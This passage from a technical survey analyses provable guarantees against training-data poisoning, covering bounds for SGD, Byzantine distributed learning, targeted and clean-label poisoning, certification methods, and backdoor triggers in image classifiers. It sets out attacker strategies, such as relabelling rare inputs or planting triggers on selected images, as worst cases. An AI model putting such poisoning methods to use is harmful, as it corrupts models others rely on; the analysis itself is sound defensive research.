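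In the worst case, the fraction η of training examples with the lowest loss are each counted at the highest loss that any possible example could have. For zero–one loss, this turns correct predictions on a fraction η of the examples into mistakes and gives the poisoned training error plus η, as before, although the theorem itself assumes a continuous loss. If the attacker can also move every example slightly, the worst loss within that range replaces the ordinary loss.

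For a loss between 0 and 10 with a training average of 0.2, a 1% budget can add as much as 0.1 to the bound, which is half the training average. If the loss has no maximum, as with cross-entropy, the bound is infinite unless something else limits the loss.

This treatment of suspicious examples is the opposite of the usual one in robust statistics, which removes outliers. Removing outliers is safe only under assumptions about the clean distribution, because without them the false examples might be the ones the classifier fits perfectly. Bennouna and Van Parys prove that, when sampling error is negligible, any other bound valid for all distributions must be at least as large as theirs.

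For finite samples, they enlarge the set of distributions to allow for sampling error, with a parameter ρ for the size of the allowance. The chance that the bound fails for any classifier is then at most

exp(−ρn + M ln(4/τ))

where M is the number of balls of radius τ needed to cover the space of all possible examples. The finite-sample bound also lets every example move by an extra τ and raises the budget to η + τ. The complexity of the class doesn't appear anywhere, so the guarantee covers even a class of networks that can fit random labels. A classifier that merely memorises its sample gets no benefit, because it is wrong on slightly moved copies of its training examples.

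However, M is enormous for images. Covering all possible CIFAR-10 images to within a tenth of the colour range takes 5³⁰⁷² balls, or about 10²¹⁴⁷, and n would have to be even larger. The space of realistic images is much smaller, but nobody knows its covering number. In practice, Bennouna and Van Parys suggest choosing the parameters by validation, which gives up the formal guarantee.

### Gradient descent on poisoned data

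Practitioners train with SGD and don't search a class exhaustively. Wang, Mianjy and Arora (2021), in *Robust Learning for Data Poisoning Attacks*, analysed what poisoning does to SGD by treating every attack as a disturbance of the gradients. At step t, the learner receives the true gradient plus an error of length z_t, which is at most Z. If the loss is convex, the weights have length at most B and the gradients have typical length G, then the average of the weights over T steps has an expected excess loss of at most

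5B(G + Z)/(2√T) + 2B(z₁ + … + z_T)/T

The first term shrinks with more steps. The second is proportional to the average disturbance, and a matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid a term of this order.

With B = G = 1, replacing an example changes its gradient by at most 2. If the attacker does this to 1% of 50,000 examples and SGD makes one pass, the two terms are 0.034 and 0.04, for a loss that varies by at most 2 over the allowed weights. More data reduces the first term but not the second if the poisoned share stays at 1%. For poisoning to add almost nothing to the error, the total disturbance must be at most of order √n, or a couple of hundred examples out of 50,000. In linear classifiers trained on up to 60,000 MNIST images, Wang and colleagues saw the behaviour change at a corruption level of about 250, which is close to √60,000.

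They then extended the analysis to networks with one hidden layer, where SGD trains only the first layer of weights. The theorems bound the average population error of the networks that SGD passes through, assuming that the clean data are separable with margin m in the feature space of an infinitely wide network at the start of training. In the table, h is the width of the hidden layer, p is the number of input coordinates, and every input has length 1. The table omits constants and logarithms.

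| Attack | What the attacker may do | Error bound |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-label, larger changes | Move each input by up to m/√p, and all inputs together by up to m²√n | 1/(m²√n) |
| Clean-label, tiny changes | Move every input by up to 1/√(hp) | 1/(m²n) |
| Label flips | Flip a share of the labels that shrinks roughly like 1/√n | 1/(m²√n) |

The results are hard to use on real data. For 50,000 images and a margin of 0.1, the first bound is about 1,500% with the logarithms included and the unknown constant set to 1. Even at a margin of 0.5, the largest the definition allows, it is 59%. The second bound is lower, about 7% for a margin of 0.1, but the theorem then requires more than ten billion hidden units. At that width, the attacker may move each image by only about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, hundreds of times less than changing one colour value by one level.

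The theorems also set an upper limit on network width, which is unusual because theory for clean data generally favours wider networks. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with convolutional networks of widths from 10 to 100,000, accuracy kept rising with width on clean data, but on poisoned data it rose, levelled off and then fell. This fits the theory, but Wang and colleagues point out that they haven't proved that very wide networks must fail. The upper bound on the error no longer applies beyond a certain width, but that doesn't show that the error rises there.

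### Poisoned workers and false gradients

Sometimes many computers train a model together, each on its own data. A server collects a gradient from every worker, combines them and updates the model. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, first posted in 2025, compare two threats in this setting:

- **Data poisoning:** misbehaving workers follow the algorithm honestly, but on data that an attacker fixed before training.
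- **Byzantine failures:** misbehaving workers can send the server any numbers they like, watch all the communication and adapt to it.

Earlier work had found the same guarantees on training loss for both threats, although Byzantine attacks did more damage to test performance in experiments. To explain this, Boudou and colleagues used algorithmic stability, measuring how far two training runs separate when they differ in one example held by an honest worker. Their server uses a robust rule called SMEA. If b of the A workers may be misbehaving, SMEA averages the A − b gradients that vary least among themselves.

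With n examples per worker and a smooth convex loss, the stability under data poisoning is

γ ≤ 2sL²T · ( b/(A − b) + 1/((A − b)n) )

where s is the step size, L limits the gradients and T is the number of steps, as in the bound by Hardt and colleagues. Without misbehaving workers it reduces to that bound. The term b/(A − b) is new and doesn't shrink as n grows. Under Byzantine failures, Boudou and colleagues prove that the corresponding term is at least of order √(b/(A − 2b)) once a third of the workers misbehave. For 15 workers, ignoring constants, the terms compare as follows:

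| Misbehaving workers | Data poisoning, b/(A − b) | Byzantine failures, √(b/(A − 2b)) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 1.4 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 2.6 |

A case with three workers shows why the new term is unavoidable. The model has a single weight, and the loss is linear, so each worker's gradient stays constant. Two honest workers have gradients 0 and −L, and a poisoned one has a gradient just below L. The server averages the closest pair, 0 and the poisoned value, so the weight moves down at every step. If changing one of the first worker's examples makes that worker's gradient slightly negative, the two honest workers become the closest pair, and the weight moves up at every step instead.

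Byzantine workers can do more because their gradients need not come from any data. Suppose 5 of 15 workers are Byzantine, and half of the 10 honest workers have gradient L while the other half have −L. If the attackers send 2L, the server discards the honest workers at −L and averages the rest, which moves the weight faster than any real gradient could. If the attackers see that an honest example has changed, they instead send an enormous number. The server then ignores them and averages the honest gradients, which nearly cancel, so the weight ends up far from where it would have been with the original example.

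Stability normally gives only an upper bound on the generalisation gap. Boudou and colleagues constructed a case, with one example per worker, in which the expected gap equals the stability divided by 4(A − b). They simulated it with 15 workers, five training steps and between one and seven misbehaving workers. Under poisoning, the measured gap closely matched the formula, including its constant. The formula gives 0.15 for five poisoned workers. The Byzantine attack produced a larger gap for every number of misbehaving workers. When fewer than one third of workers misbehave, it has not been proved that the difference is more than a constant factor.

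The match shows that the formula is accurate in a worst case built for the purpose, but ordinary data may behave differently. The stability bound is also weak over realistic training times. Suppose 100 workers hold 500 images each and one worker is poisoned. With L = 1 and a step size of 0.01, the bound on the gap is 0.10 after one pass and exceeds 1 after ten. The additive bound adds only one percentage point for the same 1% of poisoned data, but it requires uniform convergence. If the loss is strongly convex (it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere), the stability bound stops growing with T.

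### Small overall error, certain failure

A limit on the population error doesn't determine which inputs the classifier gets wrong. In the nasty-noise example, the overall error is only 2%, but the classifier gets the rare input wrong every time. If that input stands for one model of truck, the classifier mislabels every photograph of that model, even though its average error over all photographs is low.

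The additive bound of 4.3% means that any one poisoned training set causes mistakes on at most 4.3% of inputs. But an attacker who knows the target in advance can prepare a different poisoned set for each target, so the share of inputs open to attack can be much larger. Hanneke and colleagues show that in the realizable setting this share can be of order dη, where d is the VC dimension, even for the best learner. In *Robust learning under clean-label attack*, Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021) found that some learners with optimal guarantees on clean data, such as support vector machines for linear classifiers, can still leave a large share of inputs open to attack when the attacker adds only correctly labelled examples, in any number.

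## Poisoning that aims at one chosen input

The best possible guarantee against an attacker who picks one input in advance depends on both the poisoning budget η and the VC dimension d of the hypothesis class. It therefore becomes vacuous at a much smaller η than the bounds on overall error do.

### A training set that depends on the test input

Instance-targeted poisoning is a game with five steps:

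1. The attacker chooses the distribution D.
2. Chance supplies a clean sample S of n examples and a target (x₀, y₀), all independent draws from D.
3. The attacker inspects both and changes up to ηn examples in S, which gives S′.
4. The learner receives S′ but not the target, and returns a classifier f_S′.
5. The attacker wins if f_S′(x₀) ≠ y₀.

Letting the attacker choose D means that a guarantee has to hold for every distribution. The quantity to bound is the targeted error:

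P[ f_S′(x₀) ≠ y₀ for some S′ that differs from S in at most ηn examples ]

Ordinary bounds don't limit this quantity because they apply to mistakes on an input that is independent of the classifier, but here f_S′ depends on x₀ through S′.

A target is vulnerable if the model trained on clean data already gets it wrong or if some S′ changes the model's prediction. The targeted error is therefore at least as large as both the clean error and the share of inputs whose prediction the attacker can change, and at most their sum. Hanneke and colleagues call resistance to such changes prediction stability. It is more demanding than algorithmic stability because the attacker changes many examples and chooses them based on x₀.

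In an early general result from 2021, Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody showed that, at least in the realizable setting, a class learnable from clean data stays learnable under this attack if η shrinks to zero as n grows. This condition covers an attacker who changes √n examples, but not one who changes a fixed share of them, such as 0.1%.

### Voting over small blocks

For a fixed budget in the realizable setting, Hanneke and colleagues proved that the best achievable targeted error is of order dη. Their learner refines a partition-and-vote method that Gao and colleagues had used:

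1. Split the sample into about 7ηn blocks of 1/(7η) examples each.
2. Train a separate classifier on each block.
3. Return the majority vote.

With 50,000 images and a budget of 0.1%, there are 350 blocks of about 143 images. The attacker's 50 changes can spoil at most 50 blocks, so the learner can lose the vote on x₀ only if at least 125 other classifiers are wrong about x₀ even without the attack.

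That is unlikely if each classifier is accurate. The one-inclusion graph algorithm, from 1994, has an expected error of at most d/(m + 1) after training on m clean examples, which is below 7ηd for blocks of this size. Hanneke and colleagues then bound the targeted error by 42ηd using Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be far above its average. They didn't try to find the best constant. Using 4ηn blocks in the same argument lowers the bound to 16ηd when ηn is large, or 16% for d = 10 and η = 0.1%.

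The sample size n doesn't appear in this bound. More data adds voters, but the number of examples the attacker can change grows in proportion, and each voter still learns from the same small number of examples. Larger blocks would make the voters more accurate, but then each poisoned example would affect a larger share of the votes.

The vote is usually not in the class, but Hanneke and colleagues also give a proper learner for classes with a finite projection number. For linear classifiers, its bound is 20ηd³, which is 2,000% in the same example.

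### Why the VC dimension multiplies the budget

The factor d is unavoidable. Suppose the class can label d inputs in every possible way, d − 1 of them have probability η/2 each, and the last has the remaining probability. Each rare input then appears about ηn/2 times in the sample. With probability at least one half it appears no more than ηn times, in which case the attacker can relabel every copy. If the true labels of the rare inputs are random, the other examples contain no information about the relabelled input's true label, so the learner can only guess it.

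The rare inputs have total probability (d − 1)η/2, so the targeted error is of order dη. For large d this is far above the 2η of nasty noise, because the attacker only has to hide one rare label at a time and any of the d − 1 rare inputs can be the target.

In the image example, 200 rare models of truck might each make up 0.05% of the photographs, or about 25 training images. An attacker with 50 changes can hide the correct label of any one model. All 200 models, which together make up 10% of inputs, are therefore open to attack, although each poisoned training set affects only one or two of them.

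### The poisoned coin

In the agnostic setting, poisoning can do harm even when there is only one possible input. If that input's label is 1 with probability q, learning amounts to predicting the toss of a biased coin. The attacker sees the toss that the learner must predict, then changes up to ηn of the n earlier tosses that the learner is given. A learner who knew q would be wrong with probability min(q, 1 − q).

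The obvious strategy, predicting the majority of the tosses, does much worse than random guessing. In 50,000 tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads is within 300 of 25,000 more than 99% of the time. In those cases, an attacker who can change 300 tosses, or 0.6%, can produce whichever majority it wants. The learner is therefore wrong more than 99% of the time, compared with half the time for guessing.

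Hanneke and colleagues proved that every deterministic learner has this weakness. Let F(q) be the probability that the learner predicts heads from clean tosses with bias q. A sensible learner has F(0) = 0 and F(1) = 1, and F is continuous, so F(q) = 1/2 for some q. At that q, a theorem by Michel Talagrand implies that changing about √(n ln n) of the n tosses is enough to reverse the prediction for almost any sample. As n grows, the fraction of tosses the attacker needs to change shrinks to zero.

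Deterministic learners can still achieve a weaker guarantee. Hanneke and colleagues give a deterministic learner whose targeted error is at most a constant times the error of the best classifier in the class, plus a term of order dη. They also show that the constant must be at least 2.

### Randomness helps, up to a point

Hanneke and colleagues left open whether a randomised learner could do better. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) proved that it can, and that the best achievable excess error is of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors.

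For the coin, the learner need only pick about 1/η tosses at random and predict their majority. With η = 0.1% that is 1,000 tosses, of which about one is poisoned. One change matters only if the 1,000 tosses are almost exactly tied, and even for a fair coin the probability of that is only a few per cent. The smaller sample also gives a rougher estimate of the bias, but the learner is likely to misjudge only nearly fair coins, for which a wrong guess adds little excess error. The total excess error is of order √η, or about 3%.

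No learner can do much better. The learner has an excess error of order √η even without an attack unless F is close to 0 at q = 1/2 − √η and close to 1 at q = 1/2 + √η. Avoiding this error therefore requires F to rise from near 0 to near 1 within a range of 2√η. For η = 0.1%, this range runs from about 46.8% to 53.2% and contains about 32 intervals of length 2η, so F must rise by about 3 percentage points in at least one of them.

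The attacker picks the bias q at the centre of that interval. If the next toss will be heads, it changes the data to look like tosses with bias q − η, which makes the learner less likely to predict heads. If the next toss will be tails, it makes the data look like tosses with bias q + η. The resulting excess error is about half the rise in F, or 1.6 points. A deterministic majority vote does far worse because its F rises from near 0 to near 1 over a range of biases of order 1/√n.

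Chornomaz and colleagues get the factor d by using d coins. Each example is a toss of a randomly chosen coin, so about n/d of the tosses come from the target coin. If the attacker uses its whole budget on those tosses, it can change a fraction dη of them, and the argument for one coin then gives √(dη).

The attacker has to fix all d biases before it knows which coin is the target, and a learner might work out one bias from a pattern in the others. Chornomaz and colleagues therefore draw each bias independently from a distribution that is hard for every learner, so the other coins contain no information about the target coin.

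### Exponential weights

Training on a small random subsample works for the coin, but for a general class a few changes in a small subsample might alter the trained classifier completely. The learner that Chornomaz and colleagues use for a finite class H instead picks a classifier h at random with probability proportional to

exp(−λ · err_S′(h))

so classifiers with fewer training mistakes are more likely. Poisoning moves each classifier's empirical error by at most η and therefore changes its weight by a factor of at most exp(λη). The sum of all the weights changes by at most the same factor. Each classifier's probability of selection thus changes by a factor of at most exp(2λη), whatever the attacker does.

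Differential privacy uses the same kind of limit. It requires that changing one person's record barely alters the probability of any output, which limits what anyone can infer about that record from the output. A guarantee for one record implies a weaker guarantee for several, such as the ηn records the attacker changes here. The selection rule is the exponential mechanism, a standard tool in differential privacy.

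A small λ makes the learner stable, and a large λ makes it accurate, since the average training error is at most (ln|H|)/λ above the minimum. Setting λ = √(ln|H|/η) makes both costs of order √(η ln|H|). The full bound on the excess error is

5√(η ln|H|) + 4√(ln(2|H|)/n)

For a class of a million classifiers, 50,000 images and η = 0.1%, this is about 66 percentage points. The additive bound for indiscriminate poisoning limits the excess error to 2.8 points with the same class, data and budget.

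If the class is infinite, the learner first reduces it to a finite list. It takes a random subsample of about ½√(d/η) examples and keeps one classifier for each way that the class can label them. It then applies exponential weights to this list, using the half of the data that the subsample did not come from. For d = 10 and η = 0.1%, the subsample has 50 examples, few enough that with probability at least 90% none of them is poisoned.

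### When the attacker sees the random bits

If the attacker knows which 1,000 tosses the learner will use, it can put all 50 of its changes there, which is almost always enough to reverse the majority when the coin is fair. Chornomaz and colleagues show how to convert any randomised learner into one that doesn't need to keep its random choices secret.

Let P(S) be the probability that the original learner, trained on S, gives x₀ the label 1. The converted learner draws u uniformly between 0 and 1 and predicts 1 exactly when u ≤ P(S). If the true label is 1, an attacker who sees u looks for the S′ within its budget that has the lowest P(S′), and can tell that the attack will work exactly when u is above that value. Since u is uniform, this happens with the same probability as the best attack on the original learner by someone who couldn't see the random bits.

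For any fixed u, the learner is deterministic, so some coin defeats it. Which coin works depends on u, and the attacker has to choose one before the learner draws u.

### How quickly the rates become vacuous

The table gives the rates for a budget of 0.1%, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Guarantee | Rate | d = 10 | d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall error, nasty noise | 2η | 0.2% | 0.2% |
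| Targeted error, realizable | dη | 1% | 100% |
| Targeted excess error, agnostic | √(dη) | 10% | 100% |

The proven constants leave a wide range around these values. For d = 10, Hanneke and colleagues prove that the worst-case targeted error in the realizable setting is between 0.03% and 42%. In the agnostic setting, Chornomaz and colleagues prove a lower bound of √(dη)/36, which is 0.3%, and an upper bound of 36√(dη) ln(e/(dη)), which is about 2,000%.

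Linear classifiers on CIFAR-10 images have d = 3,073, so dη reaches 100% with about 16 poisoned images out of 50,000. A deep network has a far larger d, so a single poisoned image makes the bound vacuous.

Collecting more data doesn't help if η stays the same. Chornomaz and colleagues show that, for any learner, some fixed distribution causes an excess error of order √(dη) at infinitely many sample sizes. These lower bounds describe the hardest distributions, but real photographs may leave fewer inputs open to attack.

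### Poison with correct labels

A clean-label attacker seems much weaker. In the version that Blum and colleagues studied, the attacker can't change or remove examples, but it can add any number of new ones, as long as they are labelled as the true classifier would label them. The true classifier belongs to the hypothesis class. A classifier that fits the poisoned sample perfectly also fits the clean part perfectly, so the ordinary realizable bound on overall error still applies.

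Whether one chosen input is safe depends on the learner. For example, suppose the class is the intervals on the line from 0 to 1, and the true label is 0 everywhere. One learner returns the longest interval that contains no training example with the label 0. To attack x₀, the attacker adds correctly labelled examples everywhere except in a gap around x₀. This gap becomes the longest, so the learner labels x₀ as 1. The attack works on every input outside the training set. Another learner returns the shortest interval that contains all the examples with the label 1. Adding correctly labelled examples can only extend this interval towards the true one, so it never causes a new mistake.

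For linear classifiers in two or more dimensions, no learner is safe in general. In the three-dimensional proof, all inputs lie on a sphere. The true boundary is a plane that cuts the sphere in a circle, and all the clean data lie on that circle with the label 1. The attacker adds examples from the mirror-image circle that touches the first one only at x₀, with their correct label, 0. The learner sees one circle of each label and can't tell which contains the clean data. The two possibilities imply different labels for x₀, so the learner is wrong half the time, however many clean examples it has.

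This attack requires data that lie exactly on the boundary. With a margin (an empty band between the two labels), protection is possible but can be extremely expensive. Blum and colleagues prove that for inputs with p coordinates, a size of about 1 and a band 1/8 wide, some distributions require at least

e^((p − 1)/128) / (192ε)

examples to keep the share of attackable inputs at ε. At the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image and ε = 1%, that is about 14 billion, whereas the ordinary d/ε rule gives about 300,000. Support vector machines, which are optimal for linear classifiers on clean data, can need more than 3 billion examples to resist even one added point. In two dimensions, by contrast, a learner based on binary search needs only slightly more data as the band gets narrower.

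Blum and colleagues also show that any deterministic learner that resists all clean-label attacks has a clean error of order 1/n, without the extra logarithmic factor that many learners have. The converse is false, because support vector machines also achieve this rate but don't resist all clean-label attacks.

Limiting the attacker to t added examples makes every class of finite VC dimension d learnable again. The learner splits the data at random into 10t + 1 blocks, trains a classifier on each, and takes a majority vote. A wrong majority needs at least 5t + 1 wrong classifiers, and the attacker can cause at most t of them. The learner needs about dt/ε examples, up to logarithms, and for some classes every learner needs at least this order. With d = 10, t = 50 and ε = 1%, that is 50,000 examples. Solving for ε with n examples gives dt/n, which is the dη rate of Hanneke and colleagues with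 η = t/n. So in the worst case, requiring the poisoned examples to be correctly labelled doesn't improve the rate when their number is limited.

All of this assumes that correct labels exist. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) extends the idea to random labels. Examples arrive one at a time, the attacker can insert any number of inputs, and the learner may decline to answer. The learner is penalised for wrong answers and for declining on genuine examples, but not for declining on inserted ones. Goel, Hanneke, Moran and Shetty introduced this setting in 2023 for noise-free labels, where each new label rules out some classifiers for certain. With noise, a single label can't rule out a classifier for certain, so the learner has to decide when it has enough evidence to update. Heinzler proves error guarantees for threshold classifiers,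 which have d = 1, and leaves richer classes as an open problem.

### Certificates for single predictions

A certificate applies to the actual training set rather than to the worst case over distributions. For one prediction, it gives a number k such that changing any k training examples would leave the prediction the same. Checking every possible change is impossible, but partition-and-vote methods make a valid k easy to compute. In 2020, Levine and Feizi introduced one such method for deep networks, Deep Partition Aggregation, which uses a fixed hash function to assign each training example to a block.

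With two labels, 50,000 images and 250 blocks of 200, a test image might get 170 votes for "truck" and 80 for "ship". If each changed image stays in its block, it can switch at most one vote, which reduces the lead of 90 by two. After 44 changes the count is still at least 126 to 124. After 45 it could be a tie. Hanneke and colleagues give the general rule:

k = (votes for − votes against)/2 − 1

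Even when all 250 networks agree, the vote is certified against only 124 changes, or about 0.25% of the data. More blocks would raise this limit, but each network would train on fewer than 200 images and would usually be less accurate.

The certificate also works if the training set in hand is the poisoned one. If it differs from the clean set in at most 44 images, the certificate covers the clean set too, so training on the clean set would have given the same prediction. That prediction may still be wrong, because this kind of certificate only guarantees that the prediction doesn't change.

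Balcan, Blum, Hanneke and Sharma set a stricter goal in 2022 with robustly-reliable learners, which certify that a prediction is correct. They can do this if the true classifier belongs to the class. If an attacker has changed at most ηn examples, the true classifier makes at most ηn mistakes on the poisoned set. So if every classifier in the class with at most ηn mistakes gives x₀ the same label, that label must be correct.

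For threshold classifiers, this can certify nearly all inputs. With 50,000 examples and 50 changes, any cut-off that makes at most 50 mistakes on the poisoned set makes at most 100 on the clean set, so at most 100 clean examples lie between it and the true cut-off. Only inputs within 100 clean examples of the true cut-off on either side, about 0.4% of the total, can lack a certificate. In richer classes, the classifiers that fit the poisoned set this well can disagree over a much larger region.

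### Certifying a whole training run

Voting requires hundreds of separately trained models. Another approach keeps ordinary training and calculates how far poisoning could move the weights. Abstract Gradient Training does this by replacing each weight with an interval containing every value the weight could have under an allowed attack.

For example, suppose each training step averages the gradients of 100 examples, one of them poisoned, after limiting every coordinate to between −1 and 1. With a step size of 0.1, the poisoned example can shift a weight by at most 0.1 × 2/100 = 0.002 in that step. The gradients of the clean examples depend on the weights, so in the next step they are uncertain too, and the intervals widen again. The intervals also allow every weight to take its worst value at once, even if no single attack could produce that combination. The final bound is valid but may be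 too wide to certify anything. MIBP-CERT, a later method, replaces the simple intervals with an optimisation problem for each training step, but it still overestimates what the attacker can do.

Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, remove this overestimate by writing the attack, all the training steps and the final test as a single optimisation problem. A yes/no variable for each training example records whether the attacker changed it, and the number of changed examples must stay within the budget. The attacker knows everything about the training procedure and may move an example within a fixed range or replace it altogether. Solving the problem to optimality yields the most damaging attack and a proof that no attack within the budget does more damage.

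The method requires so much computation that it is limited to very small models. For a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, it needs an extra yes/no variable for each unit every time training uses an example. With 100 units and 1,000 examples, that is 100,000 variables for one pass through the data. Problems of this type are NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves all of them in a reasonable time. Sosnin and colleagues exactly certified small linear models. They see the method mainly as a way to study optimal attacks and find where the faster methods lose precision.

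All three methods assume fixed starting weights and a fixed order of training examples, with each poisoned example in the position of the one it replaces. The certificate is therefore valid for one random seed. It holds even if the attacker knows that seed, because the calculation assumes they do.

### From certificates to population error

If the owner has clean test examples that were not used in training, they can use certificates for single predictions to draw a conclusion about the population. For each test example, the owner checks whether the prediction is both correct and certified against k changes. The owner fixes the model and the certification method before testing, so the one-classifier version of Hoeffding's inequality applies to the share of examples that fail this check.

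If 7,200 of 10,000 test images pass with k = 44, the failure rate on the test set is 28%, and the population rate is at most 29.4% with 95% confidence. If the training set was clean, an attacker who can make up to 44 changes to it could therefore cause a mistake on at most 29.4% of inputs, even with a different poisoned set for each input. This bound doesn't involve the VC dimension, so it can be useful for deep networks.

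If the training set in hand may already be poisoned, the attack budget must be halved, from 44 changes to 22. This is because any set within 22 changes of the clean one is within 44 changes of a set that has up to 22 poisoned examples. By the same test result, at most 29.4% of inputs are then open to an attack with 22 changes.

The population figure is an average over inputs from D, so an attacker who can choose the target will look for an unprotected one. For a particular photograph, the owner needs that photograph's own certificate. The figure also doesn't cover images to which the attacker adds a trigger, because those are no longer drawn from D.

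## Error bounds for networks trained on backdoored data

The theorems on instance-targeted poisoning assume that the target is drawn from D, so they don't cover backdoors. In the voting learner of Hanneke and colleagues, for example, the classifiers trained on untouched blocks usually classify such a target correctly. But D may never produce an image with a trigger on it, and in that case a network can give any answer on such images without changing its error on D.

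Analysing a backdoor therefore requires one bound on the clean error and another on the trigger error, P[f(x + t(x)) ≠ ℓ], because either error can be small while the other is large. With ten equally common labels and "truck" as the target label ℓ, an accurate network that ignores the trigger has a trigger error of about 90%, since it labels only the trucks as "truck". A network that labels every image "truck" has a trigger error of zero and a clean error of 90%.

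Yu and colleagues bound both errors in terms of how well the network fits the poisoned training set S′. Their attacker adds the trigger to a fraction α of the truck images, chosen at random. If trucks make up a share κ of the data, the poisoning budget is η = ακ. In the running example, α and κ are both 10%, so η is 1%. Neither bound depends on how the owner trained the network.

### Finding a clean sample inside the poisoned one

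The clean-error theorem covers all networks of a given width and depth at once. With probability at least 1 − δ − O(1/n), every such network f satisfies

err_D(f) ≤ (4 − 2α)/(1 − α) · err_S′(f) + complexity term + sampling term

The standard proof fails because S′ isn't an independent sample from D. But the attacker leaves most images alone, so Yu and colleagues look for parts of S′ that still behave like independent draws:

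1. Split the population error by label. It equals (1 − κ) times the error on the other nine labels plus κ times the error on trucks.
2. The attacker never touches images with other labels. S′ contains about (1 − κ)n of them, and almost certainly at least half that number. Pick (1 − κ)n/2 at random. They are independent draws from the non-truck part of D, so the standard Rademacher bound applies to them. At worst, all of the network's n · err_S′(f) mistakes on S′ fall in this subset, which makes its error there 2err_S′(f)/(1 − κ).
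3. Because the attacker picked its trucks at random, the untouched trucks are still a fair sample of trucks. Pick (1 − α)κn/2 of them. If all the mistakes fall in this subset instead, its error is 2err_S′(f)/((1 − α)κ).
4. Multiply the two errors by 1 − κ and κ and add them. The result is 2err_S′(f) + 2err_S′(f)/(1 − α), which is the first term of the theorem.

In the running example, the subsets have 22,500 and 2,250 images and the factor is 4.2. A network that misclassifies 2% of S′ therefore has a clean error of at most 8.4% plus the other two terms. The factor is 6 when α is 50% and 22 when α is 90%. It grows without limit as α approaches 100%, because the training set then contains hardly any clean trucks.

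The factor is 4 even when α is zero, whereas the ordinary bound for clean data has a factor of 1. The proof loses a factor of two by counting every mistake in both subsets, and another by discarding half of each group. The number of trucks in 50,000 images is rarely more than 200 away from 5,000, so the proof could avoid both losses by keeping nearly all the clean images and counting each mistake once. The factor would then be about 1/(1 − α), or 1.11 in the example. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) has a similar factor, 1/(1 − k/n) for k poisoned examples out of n, which is 1.01 for 500 examples in 50,000.

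The trigger doesn't appear in the clean-error bound, but it can affect the training error. If the trigger made trucks look exactly like ordinary ships, no network could fit both the poisoned trucks and the real ships. Yu and colleagues prove a proposition about this effect, but it guarantees a large training error only with probability below κⁿ, which is less than 1 in 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ for 50,000 images and κ = 10%. They expect no such conflict in practice, where triggers are faint and networks are large.

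### The complexity term for real networks

For networks with l layers of width h and k possible labels, the complexity term is of order

√( k h² l² / (n(1 − α)²) )

It comes from the VC dimension, which is of order h²l² for such networks, up to logarithmic factors. The table sets the unknown constant to 1 and uses ten labels, 50,000 images and α = 10%.

| Network | Width | Layers | Complexity term |
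|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny network | 10 | 3 | 47% |
| Ordinary fully connected network | 512 | 5 | about 4,000% |
| Network with the depth of ResNet-18 | 512 | 18 | about 14,500% |

ResNet-18 has at most 512 channels in a layer, but each channel contains many units, so using a width of 512 understates the bound. Even at that width, reducing the last figure to 10 percentage points would take about 100 billion images. The appendix also drops a logarithmic factor at the end of its calculation, and restoring it would more than triple the figures in the table. By contrast, the sampling term is at most 1.8 percentage points at 95% confidence.

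The theorem is therefore vacuous for any network that people would use on CIFAR-10. Most of these networks fit their training data almost perfectly, so the factor of 4.2 hardly matters and the complexity term determines the value of the bound.

The appendix also proves a general form for any class of predictors and any loss between 0 and 1. It replaces the formula in h and l with the Rademacher complexities of the class on the two groups of images, so a better estimate of complexity could improve the theorem without a new argument about poisoning. If the two complexities are equal, the complexity term would still be about 4.2 times as large as for clean data, so a term of 5 points would become 21.

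### Adding the poisoning budget or multiplying the training error

The additive bound for indiscriminate poisoning, err_S′(f) + η + ε, also applies to a backdoored training set. The next table compares the parts of the bounds that don't involve complexity or sampling.

| α | η | Error on S′ | Additive bound | Yu and colleagues | With factor 1/(1 − α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0 | 1% | 0 | 0 |
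| 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 8.4% | 2.2% |
| 90% | 9% | 0.1% | 9.1% | 2.2% | 1% |
| 90% | 9% | 2% | 11% | 44% | 20% |

The multiplicative bound is tighter when the network fits the poisoned data very closely. For α = 10%, the two bounds are equal at a training error of about 0.3%. If the attacker puts the trigger on every truck, the multiplicative bound is infinite, while the additive bound adds only 10 percentage points.

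For a small class, the idea of extracting a clean sample can give a much stronger bound than the theorem does. Suppose the class has a million classifiers and one of them makes no mistakes on S′. That classifier also makes no mistakes on either clean subset, so applying the realizable bound to each subset limits its population error to about 0.15%, with roughly 95% confidence. The additive bound can't go below 1%, however much data there is.

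This advantage depends on the attacker picking the trucks at random. Suppose one model of truck makes up 10% of all truck photographs, and the attacker adds the trigger to every training photograph of it. In the worst case, a network can fit S′ perfectly and still mislabel every clean photograph of that model. Its population error is then 1%, which is exactly what the additive bound allows. The multiplicative bound would be wrong here, because with enough data it would limit the error to nearly zero.

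Yu and colleagues' informal version of the theorem requires only that the attacker poison no more than a fraction α of the trucks, but their description of the attack and the lemma behind step 3 both require the attacker to choose those trucks at random. Actual attackers may not choose at random. *WICKED ODDITIES* reports that early clean-label attacks added triggers to random images, but that later attackers have used several methods to select images that contribute more to the attack. The additive bound also covers attackers who select their images.

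Yu and colleagues randomly chose 1,000 to 4,000 of the 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images with one label and added triggers to them. Across nine triggers, ResNet-18's test error was 8–10% with 1,000 poisoned images and 10–12% with 4,000. Over the same range, the theorem's factor rises from 4.5 to 12 and η rises from 2% to 8%. More poison raised the clean error, but by much less than either bound allows.

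### Why fitting the training data isn't enough to plant a trigger

In an attack with relabelled images, such as BadNets, the training set contains, for example, images of ships with the trigger, labelled "truck". These images are direct examples of what the attacker wants the network to learn, so an ordinary generalisation bound on the poisoned examples also bounds the trigger error.

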